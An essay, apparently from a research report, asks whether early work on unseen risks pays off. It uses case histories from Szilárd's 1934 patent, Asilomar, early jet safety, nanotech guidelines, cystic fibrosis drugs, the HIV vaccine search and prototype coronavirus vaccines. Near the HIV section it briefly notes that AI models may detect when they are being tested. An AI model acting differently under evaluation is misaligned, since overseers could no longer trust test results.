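The antibiotic case shows how much half an hour of research can miss. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin would make their microbes resistant to it. Korzekwa dated the warning more than 20 years before the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria. But researchers had described resistant staphylococci by 1942, and Fleming said in the same lecture that resistance had occasionally developed in patients. The mistake matters because years in advance count heavily in Korzekwa's formula, which gives 9.6 marks to someone who acts 20 years ahead and 2.75 to someone who acts when the threat is already present. If he gave Fleming credit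 for 20 years, correcting it would remove (9.6 − 2.75) × 20 ÷ 44, or about 3.1 points. Antibiotic resistance would then score about 4.0, below Hurricane Katrina.

### Leó Szilárd and the chain reaction

Szilárd, a Hungarian who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933. This was five years before the discovery of fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, and 12 years before the atomic bomb (Bernstein, 1987, *Leo Szilard*). His idea depended on the neutron, a particle that physicists had discovered only the year before. It has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without being repelled. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another reaction, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After about 80 doublings, the reactions would have consumed roughly as many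 atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilárd applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on his blog Restricted Data, describes it as a good idea surrounded by mistakes. Szilárd knew of no element that would behave as he needed. In his main example, carbon and beryllium passed neutrons back and forth, partly in bound pairs, which nobody had observed. Each reaction would have set off only one more, so the chain could not have grown into an explosion. A passage in an early draft mentioned uranium and thorium and came much closer to the truth, but Szilárd took it out.

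Wellerstein thinks that people in 1934 were right not to take the patent very seriously. A reader of the blog objected that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had suggested in 1920 that clusters of neutrons might exist. Wellerstein replied that it was reasonable to speculate about such particles but odd to patent a process that required them.

Szilárd asked the War Office to keep the patent secret, and it refused. The Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he had warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, as AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* recounts. It is not certain what he hoped to achieve. Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd never expected a patent to stop the Germans and wanted to make British officials interested enough to pay for research. They were not interested. Grace also considered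 the possibility that he wanted to keep the technology hidden. The patent did neither, according to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her study of Szilárd. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on AI risk and published both of her reports. It would have had reason to welcome an encouraging precedent, which makes her sceptical findings more credible.)

When Leo Szilard heard about fission in early 1939, he saw at once that it might produce the chain reaction he had been looking for. He ran a small experiment and found that splitting uranium released spare neutrons. He also asked other physicists not to publish on the subject. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published his own count of the neutrons. His paper led several governments to start nuclear weapons programmes.

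The campaign still led physicists to set up a system for screening papers before publication, which gradually became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Grace concluded that Szilárd probably slowed the German project somewhat, meaning that a reasonable person would have expected his efforts to slow it. However, the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so any delay he caused may have made little difference to the war.

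Szilárd is best known for the letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, warning that Germany might build atomic bombs. Wellerstein disputes the many popular accounts that treat this letter as the start of the Manhattan Project. It led to a small advisory committee, which paid for experiments and by 1941 thought a bomb too difficult to build during the war. British scientists, who had concluded that the United States could build one, gave the decisive push by persuading Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research. Bush took over the work from the committee and greatly expanded it. Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed without the letter, though he admits that this is speculation.

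Some of the most accurate predictions had little effect. During World War II, Szilárd, Bush and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr all worried that nuclear weapons would lead to an arms race. Bush lobbied for international control of the bomb before any other country had one, but governments abandoned the idea as relations with the Soviet Union deteriorated.

Szilárd's case therefore offers modest support for early work. He described the wrong reaction in 1934, but five years of thinking about it prepared him to recognise the right one. Ord calls this kind of benefit self-improvement, meaning the benefit of having acquired a skill early. Szilárd's head start was small, because Joliot-Curie's group measured the neutrons at about the same time without having filed a patent like his. Most of what Szilárd achieved came after the discovery of fission, when he could do experiments and other physicists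 had a reason to listen.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

The Asilomar conference dealt with recombinant DNA, a technology that scientists were already using to join DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, with DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. The natural next step was to put the result into living *E. coli*, which is found in everyone's intestines. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

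The following year Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited, then worried. NIH's *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (2022), a slide deck by the biologist David Baltimore, mentions fears about small pieces of DNA that could spread by themselves and carry genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer. Scientists also worried about new plant diseases and about gut bacteria that could digest cellulose, the main material of plants.

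In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend three types of recombinant DNA experiment, and they all did. The Asilomar conference met in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. Its organisers, who included Berg and David Baltimore, doubted until the end that the participants would agree on anything.

The participants agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that required more precautions for more dangerous experiments. The rules set four levels of precaution and ruled out a further class of experiments for the time being. Some precautions were physical, such as special rooms and equipment, and others were biological, such as using strains of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies were free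 to ignore the guidelines but followed them, often more carefully than universities did.

NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated. In one test, scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made the new combinations seem less strange. By 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on this kind of research.

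The feared accidents never happened, and MIRI's summary of the report calls the dangers "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether scientists in 1975 should have realised this. Grace found no strong evidence that the world had been close to disaster, and no strong argument for safety that people at the time should have noticed. Many of those who urged caution probably thought the experiments would turn out to be safe, but a small chance of a new epidemic could still have justified a seven-month pause.

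It is harder to say whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Grace also points out that making accidents rarer helps much less when a single accident would be catastrophic. If organisms escape about once a month, precautions that halve that rate will halve the damage from a bug that causes stomach aches, but will only delay the disaster by about a month if the organism would destroy civilisation.

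The participants were also judging their own work. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer noticed that scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe. Many participants wanted to avoid government regulation, and the organisers excluded military uses and human genetic engineering from the agenda. On the last night, a law professor explained what could happen to scientists if their research hurt someone. By most accounts, this frightened the audience and helped produce an agreement the next day.

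Asilomar, often cited as a precedent for work on AI risk, is a poor precedent for work done decades ahead. Baltimore recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they had enough to do with what was already possible. He knew of nobody who had foreseen the new methods. The conference is better evidence that scientists can agree to pause promising research over a risk nobody has yet observed. The scientists also improved laboratory safety, which was useful because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes properly.

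### Could anyone have made jets safe in 1930?

Yann LeCun thinks it is too early even to try to make future AI safe. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared it to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "Turbo-jets were not invented yet in 1930", and he said the same of human-level AI today. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reports that LeCun added that careful engineering has since made jet engines reliable.

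Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on his turbojet on 16 January 1930. He first ran an engine in April 1937, according to the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*. In 1930 the turbojet was therefore still hypothetical, but it had a design that people could examine.

The Air Ministry told Whittle that his scheme for a jet engine was impractical because no existing material could withstand such high temperatures and stresses at once, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002). British officials were too pessimistic about how long this would remain true, but they had correctly identified one of the main difficulties. The hottest parts of a jet engine still need special alloys and cooling.

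Engineers in 1930 knew other things that would matter for jets. August Wöhler had tested railway axles in the 1850s and 1860s and shown that metal can break from fatigue, under a load it has carried safely thousands of times. Builders of steam turbines had seen spinning discs vibrate until they broke. In the 1920s Wilfred Campbell of General Electric developed a way to predict the dangerous speeds, and jet engine designers still use the type of diagram named after him. The steam turbine was a good stand-in for the jet engine here because the physics of a vibrating disc is the same in both.

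A. A. Griffith, who led the Air Ministry's own work on turbines, had published a theory of how things break in 1921. He was trying to explain why glass is so much weaker than the forces between its atoms would suggest. His answer was that it contains tiny cracks. Lengthening a crack releases some of the energy stored in the stretched material, but it also takes energy to create the new surfaces. If the crack is long enough, the first quantity exceeds the second and the crack runs. The stress needed to break a piece of glass is therefore

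σ = √(2Eγ ÷ πa)

where E is the material's stiffness, γ is the energy needed to create each unit of new surface, and a is half the length of the crack. Because a is under the square root, a crack four times as long will run at half the stress.

Nobody could have used this formula to design an airliner in 1930, because metal stretches around the tip of a crack and absorbs far more energy than glass does. Engineers did not properly adapt the theory to metals until the late 1940s and 1950s. But the formula was still a general warning about small cracks. Charles Inglis had shown in 1913 that stress also concentrates around holes in a plate and can be especially severe at sharp corners.

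De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators at Farnborough put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. A fatigue crack had started at a corner of one of the windows, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated.

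De Havilland's engineers had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. The two airliners broke up after 1,290 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier used the same section for a strength test at twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal slightly at its weakest points. This made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins of the aircraft that carried passengers, so the test result did not apply to them.

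The Comet's engines did not cause its crashes, so the crashes are only indirect evidence about turbojets. Engine makers also learned from accidents, however. In 1989 a disc in the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa because of a flaw in the titanium, and the fragments disabled the aircraft's controls. More than a hundred people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, and manufacturers afterwards changed how they made and inspected such discs.

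LeCun is right that nobody in 1930 could have made jets as safe as they are now, because much of the necessary knowledge came from building them and seeing them fail. But he is wrong if he means that people had nothing useful to say, since a careful engineer could have named heat, vibration, fatigue and sharp corners as dangers and recommended research on all four.

LeCun gave a fuller version of the argument in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where he said that decades of fine tuning had made airliners very safe. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. After each accident, though, people could still ground the fleet and find the cause. Trial and error is a much worse method if the first serious failure might be impossible to correct. LeCun considers such a failure preposterous because he thinks people would test a powerful system thoroughly before releasing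 it. The Comet is a difficult example for his view because its makers did test it.

LeCun does not entirely follow his own advice, either. In the same interview he said he had thought for years about how to make very intelligent AI safe, and he proposed building in objectives that the system could not violate, which is itself preparatory research. He may object mainly to studying what he considers the wrong kind of machine, since he also predicted in 2023 that developers would almost completely abandon large language models within a few years. In late 2026 the leading AI systems are still based on them, so safety research on the models of 2023 has kept more of its value than he expected.

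Many other industries have waited for visible harm before changing their rules. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes the American law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the rules on medical experiments that followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated. The ozone layer is a mixed case. Scientists had predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage it. In 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, governments agreed to phase them out. The forecast alone did not bring about a global phase-out, but because of it people had a good idea of the cause when the damage appeared.

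### Rules for machines that never came

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which machines the size of molecules would build things atom by atom, and some might copy themselves. He calculated that if a machine could copy itself in a thousand seconds, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours, provided materials did not run out. People came to use the term "grey goo" for the worst outcome, in which runaway machines would consume the living world.

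The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, held a workshop in 1999 to write safety guidelines for this technology and published them the following year. According to the guidelines, designers should make sure that no machine could copy itself in a natural environment, for example by making it depend on a fuel that does not occur in nature. They should also avoid designs that could evolve, and encrypt each machine's instructions so that a copying error would make them unreadable.

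The nanotechnology guidelines cited NIH's rules on recombinant DNA as an example of scientists regulating themselves. Like those rules, they rely on organisms or machines that cannot survive outside controlled conditions. But biologists in 1975 already had bacteria they could weaken and test, whereas nobody had built a machine the nanotechnology guidelines could apply to, and nobody has as of late 2026. Drexler himself argued in 2004, with Chris Phoenix, that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because a fixed factory would be simpler and more efficient.

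These guidelines have not been needed so far, and they are an example of the kind of writing that annoyed Nordmann, the critic of speculative nanotechnology ethics. However, a workshop and a few pages of rules cost far less than a research programme, and the later argument about factories was useful because it gave designers a reason to avoid the most dangerous kind of machine. The rules may still be useful if the technology arrives. But a funder who had spent heavily on enforcing them would have gained little from it after a quarter of a century.

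### Which cases people remember

None of the survey's 20 leads involved a technology that people prepared for and later stopped expecting. The closest was the quantum computer, which engineers are still developing. Korzekwa included some failed predictions, such as Ehrlich's famines and several religious apocalypses, so he was not collecting only successes. But he relied on cases that he, his friends or people seeking a bounty could think of, and people rarely think of guidelines written for a technology that never arrived.

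Grace's two cases were chosen in a similar way. *Can we know what to do about AI?* lists possible precedents that its compilers "came up with", including Szilárd and Asilomar. Grace found that most of the actions around Asilomar had achieved their immediate aims, but noted that this was perhaps to be expected, since she had chosen them because they turned out to be important.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a hundred groups each prepare for a different technology. Ten of the technologies arrive, and the preparation helps in five of those cases. If historians write about all five successes but only one of the other 95 cases, their readers will see five successes in six and conclude that preparation nearly always works, although it helped in only 5 per cent of cases.

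Individual stories are also told selectively. Wellerstein complains that popular accounts of Szilárd leave out his mistakes, which makes a patent full of wrong guesses look like a blueprint for the bomb. He suggests that a visionary may just be "a crank who later turns out to be correct". If physicists had never discovered fission, Szilárd's patent would now be an obscure document about particles that do not behave as he hoped.

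Some successes are also hard to recognise. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle dates after 1999. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the work had been unnecessary. The bias can therefore run in both directions, although forgotten failures seem likely to outnumber unnoticed successes, since most predicted technologies do not arrive close to schedule.

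AI Impacts raises the question of whether people rarely make early efforts of this kind or often make them and fail, which the existing cases don't settle. To answer it, a historian would have to choose cases before finding out how they ended. A panel later did this for forecasts, using Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list of a hundred likely innovations. One place to start is with secret patents like Szilárd's. He kept his secret under a 1907 British law that applied to any invention assigned to the government as a weapon, so other inventors could have used the same procedure. The historian could take a sample of those patents and count how many of the weapons anyone built and how often the early warning made a difference.

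## How cures for untreatable diseases were found

Medicine has many more cases to study than the history of early warnings, and researchers have sometimes recorded the failures as well as the successes. These cases are relevant to a simple argument for studying future risks, which is that looking for a cure nobody has is plainly science, so looking for a way to make a future AI system safe is too.

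The argument counters one objection, that a field cannot be scientific if nobody knows whether its problem has a solution. The first cancer researchers did not know whether they would find a cure either, and many of them spent whole careers on ideas that failed.

The comparison fails because doctors looking for a cure can study people who already have the disease. In the 1980s no treatment corrected the cause of cystic fibrosis, but doctors could measure the salt in a patient's sweat, examine the lungs and compare sick children with their healthy brothers and sisters. They could also test in a trial whether a drug worked. The argument is therefore a fair defence of research on failures that present AI models already show, but a poor one for research on failures that no existing system can produce.

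### Tracing advances back to their sources

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether the research it paid for was worth the money. In *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists compared 20 weapon systems with the ones they had replaced and traced 710 of the new ideas to the people who first tried them. Only a handful came from undirected research, which is done to expand knowledge without a particular use in mind. Over 85 per cent of the technological advances came after someone working on an application had defined the problem.

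Early results came out in 1966 and alarmed supporters of basic research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research in the United States, commissioned a rival study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES. It covered five inventions, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. All five originated in research with no practical mission, and such research made up about 70 per cent of the events in their histories.

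Two medical scientists, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, thought it was a mistake to apply lessons from weapons to medicine. They asked physicians to name the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they chose 529 key articles that had made the advances possible. They published their results in 1976, and *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes them. In 41 per cent of the articles, the authors had not suggested that their work had any bearing on human disease. The share ranged from 16 per cent for the prevention of polio to 56 per cent for new methods of diagnosis.

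### Why the studies disagreed

Project Hindsight and TRACES covered different lengths of time. The Hindsight teams counted only work done after 1945 and finished collecting data in 1967, so no work they counted could be more than about 22 years old. Yet their report found that some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used in a weapon, compared with about nine for basic research on an assigned problem. TRACES went back to the 1850s and found that research without a mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the invention, so most of it would have been too old for Hindsight to count.

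Hindsight's defenders reasonably reply that the number of events fell going back towards 1945, when it should have risen if the teams had cut off a large body of useful older work. However, most of the events were advances in technology, so the overall decline is weak evidence about the science behind them.

The choice of cases also affected the results. Comparing the Minuteman II missile with the Minuteman I mostly reveals improvements, because both missiles depend on the same physics. TRACES chose new kinds of inventions, which are more likely to depend on a recent scientific discovery. Hindsight also counted the transistor the same way as a minor improvement to a component. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that people who knew no quantum physics could hardly have invented the transistor, and warned readers not to use Hindsight's findings to judge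 the value of basic science.

Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific. They had not explained how they chose the physicians, how many of those they asked had replied, or how they counted the votes. When independent reviewers picked key articles from the same lists, they chose an average of 8.4 per list, while Comroe and Dripps chose 6.7. Nobody reported how often the two groups had picked the same articles.

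Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for newborn intensive care but gave up because they could not decide which knowledge to count as essential. Doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women at risk of early labour helps their babies' lungs mature. The treatment became common only after researchers combined the results of several trials, so the statistical method for combining them was essential too. By the same reasoning, a good deal of mathematics and engineering was also essential.

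They counted citations instead. They started with recent papers on five advances, collected the papers those had cited most, and repeated the step until they had four generations of papers. They then classed each paper as basic or clinical by the journal it appeared in. In the oldest generation, the share in basic journals ranged from 2 per cent for ultrasound to 23 per cent for steroids, far below the 62 per cent that Comroe and Dripps had classed as basic.

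The two results are closer than they look. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to explain a mechanism, even when its purpose was to treat a disease. Only 37 per cent of their entries were both basic and unconnected with disease. In the later study, more than a third of the papers were in unclassified journals. Leaving those out raises the highest share of basic research in the oldest generation to 39 per cent, for artificial surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs open, but the share for ultrasound is still only 3 per cent. The true share probably varies greatly between treatments, so an overall average is of little use to a funder.

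All of these studies have the same weakness as the best-known historical cases. They began with successes, so they can't show how often a given type of research succeeds. For example, if 62 per cent of the articles behind a cure were basic research, but 80 per cent of all articles published at the time were basic, then basic research contributed less than its share.

Defenders of preparatory research should be careful about citing Comroe and Dripps. Their results favour paying scientists to follow their curiosity, while people who study the dangers of future AI are trying to solve a specific problem. Hindsight seems to offer more support for targeted research, but the successful researchers in its cases usually knew in detail what the engineers needed, and they still could not do all the work beforehand. For the Lance missile, 41 per cent of the new ideas came after development had started,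 and for Minuteman II, 60 per cent did. Lance was one of at least three projects that began after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available.

### What happened to 101 promising discoveries

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) started from 101 articles rather than from successes. The articles were published in six leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, and in each one scientists had clearly stated that their discovery might treat or prevent a disease.

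| Stage reached by October 2002 | Discoveries out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| A licence for use in patients | 5 |
| Extensive use | 1 |

These discoveries had impressed the editors of leading journals, and doctors could test them on real patients, but only about one in twenty had led to a licensed treatment after some two decades. Work on problems that nobody can observe yet is unlikely to succeed more often. The comparison is loose, though, because safety research may be useful without producing a finished product.

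The study also found that discoveries rarely led to a published study in humans if they had not done so within 10 to 12 years. Clinical testing came about eight times faster when one of the discovery's authors worked in industry. The study cannot show whether companies speed up the work or are simply good at choosing discoveries that were going to succeed anyway.

### How long the successes took

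In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her colleagues examined treatments that were claimed to be effective in at least one study with 1,000 or more citations. They counted the years from the first description of the substance, in a journal or a patent, to the first such study. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases took between 14 and 44, according to the results quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

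That median combines two groups. It was about 17 years for treatments whose benefits later research had not contradicted, and 44 years for those whose benefits later research had wholly or partly refuted. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s credited it with implausibly large benefits. The long delay in such a case reflects a doubtful new claim about an old substance, not the time scientists needed to develop a treatment.

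Counting from the first description of any drug in the same class raised the overall median from 24 years to 27.

People often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three of them reached that figure by measuring different things. One added up average delays from separate studies of different stages. Another gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. The third, the study of newborn care, found a typical gap of 17 years between the newest and the oldest of four generations of papers, and tracing a fifth generation would have made the gap longer.

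Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures agree partly because older records are hard to trace, which limits how long a delay anyone can measure. Only one of the 23 papers followed research through to its use in practice. The length of the delay matters to funders because it changes the estimated return on research. For British heart research, the estimated return from health benefits was 9 per cent a year with a delay of 17 years, 13 per cent with a delay of 10 years and 6 per cent with a delay of 25 years.

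All these figures also leave out searches that have not succeeded yet. A median of 24 years among successful treatments therefore does not mean that a new search has an even chance of succeeding within 24 years.

### Cystic fibrosis

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which thick mucus blocks the lungs and other organs. In the 1950s most children with it died young. In 1989 scientists identified the gene responsible, which carries the instructions for a channel that lets chloride pass out of cells. People with the disease have two faulty copies of the gene.

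The obvious plan was to give patients a working copy of the gene. According to *Cystic Fibrosis Gene Therapy* (Cooney, McCray and Sinn, 2018), scientists showed in 1990 that this could work in cells in the laboratory, and the first trial in patients began in 1993. Many more trials followed, but by 2018 American regulators had not approved a gene therapy for the disease. The lungs are good at keeping out foreign particles, including the viruses that scientists used to carry the gene.

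A different treatment worked. Around 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, began paying a biotechnology company to look for ordinary drugs that could repair the faulty channel. The company tested huge numbers of chemicals on cells and kept the ones that increased the flow of chloride. Lopes-Pacheco (2020), in *CFTR Modulators*, credits this kind of automated screening with speeding up drug development.

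The first of these drugs, ivacaftor, won approval in 2012, 23 years after researchers discovered the gene. It helps patients with a mutation called G551D, which lets the channels reach the cell surface but keeps them from opening properly. *The Changing Epidemiology of Cystic Fibrosis* reports that after 28 days on the drug, patients had less salt in their sweat and could blow out more air in one second. As a percentage of the normal value for a healthy person, that amount of air rose by a median of 8.7 points.

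Few patients have that mutation. The most common one makes the channel fold into the wrong shape, and the cell destroys most copies before they reach the surface. Patients with this mutation need one type of drug to help the channel fold and another to help it open. The first combination was approved in 2015, and a more effective three-drug combination was approved in the United States in 2019. *Post-approval studies with the CFTR modulators Elexacaftor-Tezacaftor—Ivacaftor* reports that more than 90 per cent of patients have a gene variant that responds to the three drugs.

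The first drug for cystic fibrosis came 23 years after the discovery of the gene, and the drugs that most patients can use came 30 years after it. The first drug came 74 years after the pathologist Dorothy Andersen first described the disease in detail in 1938, and about 12 years after the screening programme started. A writer could make the research look fast or slow by choosing among these figures.

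Treatment had also helped patients long before any drug corrected the underlying defect. *Real-world experience with CFTR modulator therapy* (Tümmler and Burgel, 2023) reports that better treatment of symptoms had gradually raised median life expectancy to about 50 by 2020 in countries with good care. The new drugs arrived too late to explain most of that increase. They also cost about 170,000 Swiss francs per patient per year, according to an estimate in *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Ivacaftor, Lumacaftor, Tezacaftor, and Elexacaftor in Cystic Fibrosis*.

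### The search for an HIV vaccine

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial began in 1987, so her forecast was only slightly optimistic, though people often remember it as a promise of a finished vaccine. Her optimism was understandable, because a vaccine against hepatitis B, which also spreads through blood and sex, had been approved three years earlier.

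Large trials then failed one after another. In 2007 researchers stopped a trial of a vaccine that had protected monkeys against a laboratory-made relative of HIV. The monkey tests were a poor guide to how the vaccine would work in people. It did not protect them, and some groups of vaccinated men became infected more often than men given a placebo.

In 2009 a trial of about 16,000 people in Thailand gave the first sign that an HIV vaccine could work, with 51 infections among those who received the vaccine and 74 among those who received a placebo. The 31 per cent reduction was too small for general use, and many scientists doubted it because it might have been due to chance. Researchers adapted the vaccine for South Africa and tested it on about 5,400 people, but stopped in 2020 after counting 129 infections in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group. Another large trial, in Europe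 and the Americas, failed in January 2023.

As of late 2026, 42 years after Heckler's announcement, there is still no licensed HIV vaccine. Some researchers now hope to use a series of different vaccines to guide immune cells towards making antibodies that work against many strains. In an early trial published in 2022, 35 of the 36 people who received the first vaccine in such a series produced the kind of cell it was meant to activate. This is progress on the first step, but it does not show that the later steps will work or that the antibodies will protect anyone.

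Research on HIV has succeeded in other ways. From 1996, combinations of drugs made the infection manageable. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 women who received lenacapavir, a preventive drug injected twice a year, caught the virus. As with cystic fibrosis, scientists who understood the disease found a good solution other than the one they had first expected.

### Could anyone have told them apart?

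An observer could not have predicted which search would succeed from how long it had gone on. In 2011, 22 years after the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene, patients still had no approved drug that acted on the faulty channel, and in 2006, 22 years after Heckler's announcement, there was no HIV vaccine. Judging by results alone, the observer would have had equal reason to give up on both. Early trials in people would not have helped with the prediction either, since HIV vaccines and gene therapy for cystic fibrosis both reached that stage within a few years.

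Natural cases provided more useful evidence. The parents of a child with cystic fibrosis are usually healthy, with one faulty copy of the gene and one working copy, so a drug does not have to restore the channel completely. Most successful vaccines imitate an infection from which many people recover, but almost nobody clears HIV naturally. The virus also changes quickly enough to escape many of the antibodies the body makes against it, whereas a patient's cystic fibrosis mutation stays the same for life. Scientists knew most of this about HIV by the late 1980s, but not when Heckler spoke.

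Researchers also got feedback much faster on cystic fibrosis drugs than on HIV vaccines. They could see within weeks whether a cystic fibrosis drug was working by measuring sweat and breathing in a fairly small group of patients. No blood test could reliably show whether an HIV vaccine would protect people, so researchers had to give it to thousands of volunteers and wait years to see who became infected. Faster feedback lets a team test and rule out many more wrong ideas in the same amount of time.

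However, gene therapy for cystic fibrosis had all the same advantages and still had disappointing results. In 1990 a well-informed funder would probably have chosen it over a search for drugs. The favourable signs were evidence that the disease could be treated, but not of which treatment would work. Quick feedback helped because researchers could see that their first plan was not working well enough while they still had time to try another.

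The unfavourable signs were a reason to expect a long search for an HIV vaccine, and to pay for other ways of preventing infection in the meantime. They would not have justified abandoning the vaccine, though. Hundreds of thousands of people still die of AIDS every year, so even a small chance of success could be worth the cost.

A funder could ask the same questions about a proposed safeguard for future AI: whether anything like it already works somewhere, how soon a failure would show, and whether the problem will change in response to the solution. On the last question, AI models that can tell when they are being tested seem closer to HIV, which evolves resistance to drugs, than to cystic fibrosis, whose genetic cause does not change in response to treatment.

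## Vaccine research on diseases that had not appeared

In January 2020, American scientists designed a vaccine against a new coronavirus in a day, while the search for an HIV vaccine had gone on for almost 36 years. They worked only from the virus's genome, but they had spent years studying related viruses. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the task of Adam Shimi's imaginary doctor, who has to cure a disease that does not exist yet.

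### One virus from each family

Viruses from about 25 families can infect people, and some 120 known members of those families pose a potential risk. Making a vaccine against each would be an enormous job and would still not cover undiscovered viruses. Graham and Corbett, in *Prototype pathogen approach for pandemic preparedness*, propose studying representatives of each family in depth. Researchers find out which protein a representative uses to enter cells, what shape that protein is, which antibodies block it and which laboratory animals can catch the disease. They then design a vaccine and test it in a small first trial in people. If a dangerous relative appears, they swap the matching part of the new virus into the vaccine.

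Biologists group viruses into families by shared structure and function, so a vaccine design that suits one member of a family may suit the others. Graham and Corbett thought the work would take ten to twenty years and a relatively modest investment. In 2020, there were licensed vaccines for viruses in only 13 of the 25 families. Both worked on the coronavirus vaccine at NIH and have applied for patents on such vaccines, so they are hardly neutral, but others can check their main example.

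### Two changes to a spike

SARS appeared in 2002 and infected about 8,000 people before health authorities contained it. MERS appeared in 2012 and has killed about 36 per cent of its known patients. Coronaviruses cause both diseases and enter cells using the spikes on their surface. A spike attaches to a cell and then springs into a longer shape, which pulls the virus and the cell together. Many of the antibodies that block infection recognise the shape the spike has before it springs. Spikes made in the laboratory tend to spring on their own, so a vaccine made from them can train the immune system on the wrong shape.

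Graham's group had already solved a similar problem with a protein from RSV, a common lung virus in another family. For the coronavirus spike, researchers replaced two neighbouring amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus* explains that the prolines sit at a link between two parts of the spike and make it harder for the link to refold. In *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen* (2017), Jesper Pallesen and colleagues showed that the altered MERS spike produced high levels of protective antibodies in mice. They called the change a "generalizable strategy" for coronaviruses.

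The inventors had filed a first patent application in October 2016, according to *Prefusion coronavirus spike proteins and their use*. They could make the proteins they described, whereas Leo Szilárd had patented a nuclear chain reaction without knowing of an element that could sustain it. *Prefusion Coronavirus Spike Proteins and Their Use*, an NIH notice to companies that includes case counts from March 2018, offered the design for licensing. It described other coronaviruses as "poised to emerge as new human pathogens" and suggested delivering the design as mRNA, a molecule carrying instructions that a person's own cells would use to make the spike protein.

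In *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (2020), Corbett, Edwards and colleagues explain that they wanted to use mRNA because manufacturers can make it in weeks, while producing a protein vaccine for trials typically takes more than a year. An mRNA vaccine encoding the altered MERS spike protected mice from a lethal dose of the virus. The researchers also gave some mice too little vaccine to protect them fully, because an RSV vaccine in the 1960s had made infected children more ill. These mice lost some weight but recovered, with no sign that the vaccine had made the disease worse.

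When the genome of the new virus came out, the group added the two prolines at positions 986 and 987 of its spike without testing the change first.

| Date in 2020 | Days after the genome | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | Scientists in China release the genome |
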